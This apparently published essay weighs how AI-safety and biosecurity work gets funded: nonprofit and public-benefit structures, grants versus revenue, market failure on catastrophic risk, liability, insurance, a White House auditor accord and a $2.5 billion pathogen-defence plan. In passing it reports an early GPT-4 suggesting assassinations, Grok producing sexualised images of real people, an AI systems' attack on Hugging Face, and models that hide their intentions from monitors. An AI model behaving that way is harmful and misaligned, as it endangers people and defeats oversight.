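OpenAI once relied on an unusual legal structure to protect its mission, in which a nonprofit controlled the business and investors' returns were capped. In late 2024 the company announced plans to overhaul this structure, and critics, including three Nobel laureates, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the change. The legal scholar Gad Weiss examines such structures at OpenAI and Anthropic in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* and doubts that they protect the public much.

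His main reason is that formal control can have little effect without informal control. A director who cares only about the public may hold a veto and still give way to whoever supplies the company's capital, computing power or expertise, because the company would otherwise fail. An evaluator depends on access in the same way. Kokotajlo can vote against softening a report, but OpenAI decides whether to invite Apollo back.

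Weiss also points out that outside directors know less about the business than its founders do. Kokotajlo knows the subject well, but he will depend on Apollo's executives to tell him how staff spend their time, which is where drift would first appear.

Becoming a PBC adds less than one might expect, because directors of an ordinary company can already put safety first if they can plausibly argue that it serves shareholders in the long run. Courts rarely second-guess them, and startup investors rarely sue. Weiss is also skeptical of profit caps, which Apollo's announcement doesn't mention. Large technology companies often invest to get early access to a product, so a cap on their returns hardly affects them. A cap also gives owners less reason to give up money today for a safer and more valuable company later.

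Weiss fears that unusual structures will scare off capital and talent. Apollo's structure did not deter its investors, who offered more money than the round could take, although many had chosen Apollo partly for its mission. Weiss also advises looking past formal features to where power actually lies, which raises the question of who can remove a mission director at Apollo. The announcement does not specify this, though Apollo says it is working on further safeguards.

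### Whether grants distort less

Kat Woods, who advises people on careers in AI safety, thinks founders should try the nonprofit form first. She argues that trying to please a funder distorts an organisation's aims slightly, but the funder usually wants to improve the world too. Customers mostly want to improve their own lives, so trying to please them can pull a company much further from its aims, and more money then only speeds up the drift. She makes an exception for research so expensive that only a handful of funders could support it. If they have all said no, a company may be the only option.

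In BlueDot's essay on safety startups, Lysander Mawby and Josh Landes accept that markets are bad at pricing safety but dispute that grants keep research on course. They argue that researchers chase prestigious publications and grantmakers' approval, and that a group can spend years on the wrong problem if it keeps persuading its funders. A company learns that it has chosen the wrong problem when nobody wants its product. They even consider some mission drift healthy, because the original mission may have been wrong.

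They are right that revenue exposes certain mistakes. If Apollo's monitor gives engineers too many false alarms, they will stop paying for it, and Apollo will learn something it might have glossed over in a report to a grantmaker. But sales can't show whether the monitor would catch a model that hides its intentions well, because a customer who sees no alarm can't tell a safe agent from one that the monitor missed. A lack of customers also doesn't prove that a mission was misconceived, if most of the people it would have protected were never going to be customers.

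One reader of the essay objected that safety companies almost inevitably end up making things worse. BlueDot's side replied that there are too few examples to establish a pattern. It conceded that Anthropic, the most prominent example, began as a safety company and now advances AI capabilities, but credited the company with using its position to argue for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. With so few cases, Woods's ranking of the two forms remains a reasonable guess about incentives. The ranking also fits the OpenAI agreements only loosely, because the nonprofits there were constrained by their need for access.

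### When the safer design sells better

A company would have little reason to drift from safety work if the safest thing it could build were also the most profitable. People at Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant, use the term "alignment windfall" for an investment that a company expects to help align very powerful AI and also to improve its own finances within three to twelve months. An "alignment tax" helps with alignment but costs the company money over the same period.

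Elicit offers its own product as an example. It breaks a research question into small steps, modelled on how scientists conduct systematic reviews, and has the AI do each step separately. Its users stake their reputations on the results, so they value accuracy and want to see how the system reached its answers. Small, visible steps are also easier for people to supervise than one long calculation inside a large model.

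A more famous example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. Before OpenAI tuned GPT-4 for public release, an early version suggested targeted assassinations as a way to slow AI progress. Tuning made the model less dangerous and easier to sell. Tuning an earlier model had accounted for an estimated 5% to 20% of the total cost.

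Windfalls are attractive because they need no altruism, but their short horizon leaves out measures that would pay off only if something went badly wrong years later. A customer's idea of good behaviour may also be shallow. Human feedback teaches a model to give answers people like, but it doesn't guarantee that the model shares their aims, and Elicit admits in its case for windfalls that the method may be largely cosmetic. Governments can turn some taxes into windfalls by making unsafe designs more expensive, though the safer design then sells better only because of the law.

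Even a real advance in safety can increase the danger. Another reader of BlueDot's essay thought that AI's mistakes, including misalignment, slow its development, and feared that laboratories would treat each new safety technique as permission to race harder at the same level of risk. Ralston can't easily dismiss this concern, because he promises accelerationists that safety will speed up adoption.

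BlueDot's side replied that laboratories don't use alignment research to justify their race. They race for money, because they generally like building things, or with vague appeals to national security. More reliable AI might make it slightly harder to win public support for a pause, but it would do little to change the overall course.

This may be correct about how executives justify themselves, but it doesn't answer the objection. If money drives the race, a safety technique that makes AI easier to sell can speed up the race even if nobody cites the technique as an excuse. Human feedback did something similar when it helped turn language models into products that the public would pay for. If a monitor halved the accidents per agent and companies responded by running three times as many agents, total accidents would rise by half, and any danger the monitor can't detect would triple. Nobody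 knows whether companies would respond that strongly.

Safety work that uncovers a danger can instead give people a reason to slow down. According to NPR, a recent outside report on Anthropic's use of AI to speed up its own model development alarmed people in the field and led some to call for new regulation. A developer racing its competitors has little commercial reason to pay for such a report about itself.

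## The Bio Action Plan and risks that no customer pays to reduce

By August 2026, Ralston's team had become "a little less optimistic" that it was making a difference, according to TIME, and SAIF had begun to concentrate more on catastrophic risks. TIME doesn't explain why the team had become less optimistic. The companies in the portfolio may have struggled to find customers, which would count against Ralston's premise that businesses will pay for safety. They may instead have sold plenty of products that did little about the dangers he fears most. Or AI may have advanced faster than young companies could grow, a problem that charities would have had too.

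Ralston's essay had already conceded that profit alone was unlikely to solve some of the most serious dangers, and SAIF had wanted early warning of new pathogens from the start, so none of this is a retraction. But in 2026 he also launched a nonprofit, and he now looks to donors for most of the money for pathogen defences.

### The plan

The nonprofit helps develop the Bio Action Plan, a five-year, $2.5 billion programme of defences against engineered pathogens and pandemics. Ralston and Charlie Petty, an investor in public health, are recruiting fellows through MATS to work on it. The plan's premise is that AI and cheaper biotechnology are making dangerous pathogens easier to engineer, and that defences aren't improving fast enough to keep up. Scharfman and Strahle (2026) make a similar case in *Biosecurity Strategy*, where they put the cost of synthesising a pathogen below $100,000 and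 note that physical defences don't get cheaper as fast as computing does.

How much AI helps an amateur is less certain. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory and let some of them use leading language models while the rest had only the internet. About 5% of those with the models and 7% of those without completed the full set of virology tasks, a difference that could easily be chance. But the trial used models from 2025, and today's are much stronger. It also didn't measure how much AI would help someone with training.

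The plan has three pillars:

- **Prevent** means stopping misuse before anyone has made a pathogen. One example is DNA screening. A laboratory orders DNA by sending a sequence to a company that manufactures it, and a company that screens will check both the sequence and the customer before it ships anything.
- **Detect** means noticing an outbreak early, even if the pathogen is new. An ordinary test looks for one known virus. A "pathogen-agnostic" system can instead read all the genetic material in a sample of sewage, for instance, and flag any sequence that is spreading unusually fast.
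- **Defend** means limiting the damage once people are infected. Besides rapid vaccines and protective equipment for essential workers, this includes "biohardening", which *The Four Pillars* describes as pervasive physical barriers and layers of sterilisation. Cleaning the air in a building works against a virus that nobody has identified.

The plan lists eleven priorities under these pillars, with milestones for each year. It is also a public progress tracker meant to coordinate donors, companies and governments.

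MATS adds that most of the defensive technology already exists and that fast, coordinated deployment is missing. If so, a fund like SAIF is poorly suited to the problem. Venture capital is good at funding new products that people will want to buy, but it helps much less when a product already exists and too few people have bought it.

Some parts of the plan could still find customers, and clean air is the most promising. Petty also co-heads Intercept, a $500 million fund that aims to reduce respiratory infections. Intercept is seeking a network of buyers that includes JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard and Meta, according to AInauten's *Stripe, Anthropic and OpenAI are backing an effort to stop respiratory infections*. Petty told Respiratory Therapy that the fund is seeking corporate partners to run pilots and report back.

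An employer has a financial reason to take part. If 1,000 employees each lose four working days a year to colds and flu, and each lost day costs $400, the employer loses $1.6 million a year. Equipment that prevented a quarter of those infections would save it $400,000 a year. The same equipment would slow the spread of an engineered virus. But the employer will stop buying filters when another one would cost more than it saves in sick days, and that may be well short of what a pandemic would require.

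Diagnostics could follow a similar route, because a hospital will pay for a test that identifies what is making a patient ill. Sewage monitoring is harder to sell, since there is no patient to bill. DNA screening is harder still unless a law requires it, because the supplier bears the cost, honest customers get only a delay, and nearly all the benefit goes to people outside the sale.

Governments have not filled the gap either. Scharfman and Strahle report that the international unit supporting the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, has four staff and an annual budget of $2.2 million, which is slightly more than half the annual sales of a typical American McDonald's.

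### Why a company turns down a bargain

A market can leave a very good investment unmade. Suppose an AI company can spend $10 million on a safeguard that lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and the catastrophe would do $1 trillion of harm. On average, the safeguard prevents $1 billion of harm, a hundred times its cost.

But the company is worth $5 billion, and it can't lose more than that however bad the catastrophe is. A one-in-a-thousand reduction in the chance of losing $5 billion is worth $5 million to the company. If it cares only about its own value, it will therefore decline to spend the $10 million, even if its managers agree with every number in the calculation.

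A larger company behaves somewhat better because it has more to lose. One worth $500 billion would gain $500 million from the safeguard and should buy it. It would still turn down a safeguard that cost $600 million, even though the public would gain $1 billion. So as the leading AI companies grow, they have stronger reasons to prevent a disaster, but those reasons remain weaker than the public's.

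Medicine has the same difficulty, since a company that develops a vaccine for a pathogen nobody has released may never sell a dose. Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, warns that without the right incentives, investment in treatments and vaccines for unlikely but severe outbreaks will be too small.

The usual remedy for harm to other people is liability, which lets the victims sue. It works well when the company can pay. In the example, a court could order the company to pay $1 trillion, but the company would go bankrupt after paying the first $5 billion. The safeguard is therefore still worth only $5 million to the company, even with the threat of a lawsuit.

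Victims also have to prove who harmed them. If a terrorist consulted several AI models and bought equipment from one firm and DNA from another, a court might struggle to decide how much each company contributed. Courts could act before a disaster by awarding heavy damages after a small accident that could easily have become one. That would help with dangers that cause small accidents first, but some may not.

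Insurance would close the gap if it covered the whole loss. If the company had a fairly priced $1 trillion policy, the safeguard would cut its premium by $1 billion. But no insurer could pay a $1 trillion claim, and the company has little reason to buy cover far beyond its own value, because the extra cover would protect only its victims.

The law could require a smaller policy. If the company had to carry $20 billion of cover, the safeguard would lower a fair premium by $20 million, and the company would buy it. It would still refuse an equally effective safeguard that cost $100 million. The insurer would also have to notice that the chance of a catastrophe had fallen by one in a thousand, which is difficult without past claims to estimate that chance from. Compulsory insurance is worth having for the large accidents that insurers can cover, such as a cyberattack by an AI agent that shuts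 down several hospitals, but it would pay for only a small part of the damage from a pandemic.

### Customers created by rules

Ralston's supporters reasonably reply that governments can create the customers that the market lacks. Some advocates of commercial safety work go further and argue that companies usually spend on safety because of lawsuits, fines and nervous investors, and rarely because of ethics. The record of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, supports them. Its chatbot Grok began producing sexualised images of real people, including children, in late 2025. The company announced technical restrictions after California's attorney general opened an investigation.

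Legal pressure is growing on the other developers too. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI faces a class action over its systems' attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic has warned prospective shareholders of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", partly because it is unclear which laws cover harm done by chatbots. This uncertainty can help sell safety products, because a company that doesn't know what a court will expect may buy more protection than the law turns out to require. It can also lead a company to spend money on lawyers instead.

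In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House on internal controls and outside audits. On 3 December the six companies agreed that by 31 December each would form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. They also agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by the end of January 2027.

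This is demand for a safety product with a deadline, but a market of six customers is small. If each paid its auditor $10 million a year, the total would be $60 million, which is enough to support several evaluators of Apollo's size but unlikely to attract many venture funds. The market would be larger if the government extended the requirement to every company that builds or deploys powerful models.

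The accord also binds companies only weakly. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball notes that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor and giving it very little to examine. It could also choose a lenient auditor, just as OpenAI could choose lenient assessors.

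Audits could still reduce biological risk a little. The companies' plans for technical controls are to cover biosecurity as well as cybersecurity, according to CFi.CN's *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026). An auditor might therefore test whether a model refuses to help design a pathogen, which belongs to the Prevent pillar of Ralston's plan. But the accord won't lead anyone to sample sewage or filter the air in schools, and it doesn't cover models from developers who haven't signed.

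NTI (2025), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, asked Congress to require all federally funded researchers to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen both sequences and customers. Those researchers are a large part of the market, so a supplier that refused to screen would lose far more in sales than it saved. Suppliers would then have a commercial reason to pay for screening software.

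Such a rule is hard to keep in force. A 2024 federal framework included one, but in 2025 the Trump administration ordered a replacement within 90 days, and by February 2026 none had appeared. The largest suppliers had begun screening anyway because they expected a new rule. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, warns that screening requirements still don't cover the whole private market. An attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't check. Even a supplier that does check will be tempted to buy the cheapest software that satisfies the rule, so the quality of the screening depends on how well the government tests it.

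Governments can also buy protection themselves. Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab has up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). But public buyers tend to prepare for the previous attack. After someone posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001, federal spending on biodefence rose from about $700 million that year to about $4 billion the next. A congressional investigation later found that, over a decade, nearly half the national medical stockpile's budget had gone on one company's anthrax vaccine. These purchases were good business for the company but gave the country little protection against anything except anthrax.

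### Money from donors

A donor can count the full benefit to strangers, so a donor would pay for the $10 million safeguard that the company refused. Donors can also now fund far larger projects than Ralston's case for profit might suggest. In July 2026, *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* described a grant to Resolution, a new nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment. Of that money, $108 million is firm, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. The grant took six weeks to arrange, while Goodfire needed three rounds of investment to raise somewhat more.

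Resolution hopes to find ways to align very powerful AI with more confidence, or evidence of why this is hard. That evidence could be extremely valuable to the public, since it might persuade governments to slow development, but an AI company seems very unlikely to pay $160 million for it.

The Bio Action Plan needs about $500 million a year for five years, with each year's funding roughly three times the Resolution grant. That may be within reach. According to Stan, American philanthropy as a whole may receive a projected extra $40 billion a year after Anthropic and OpenAI list on the stock market, and the plan would take little more than 1% of that.

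Stan points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. If AI shares lost half their value, donors who had pledged shares would have half as much to give, but the models already released would be just as dangerous. Some donors may also hesitate to support work that could lower the value of their own shares.

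Something similar has already happened in biosecurity. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX failed in 2022, charities linked to it also collapsed. According to *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, their collapse and the departure of other funders took millions of dollars out of the field.

Even with reliable donors, it would be unclear who would pay after the fifth year. Sewage has to be sampled every week, filters wear out and stockpiled masks expire. Donors can pay to install these defences and show that they work, but taxpayers usually fund this kind of upkeep over decades.
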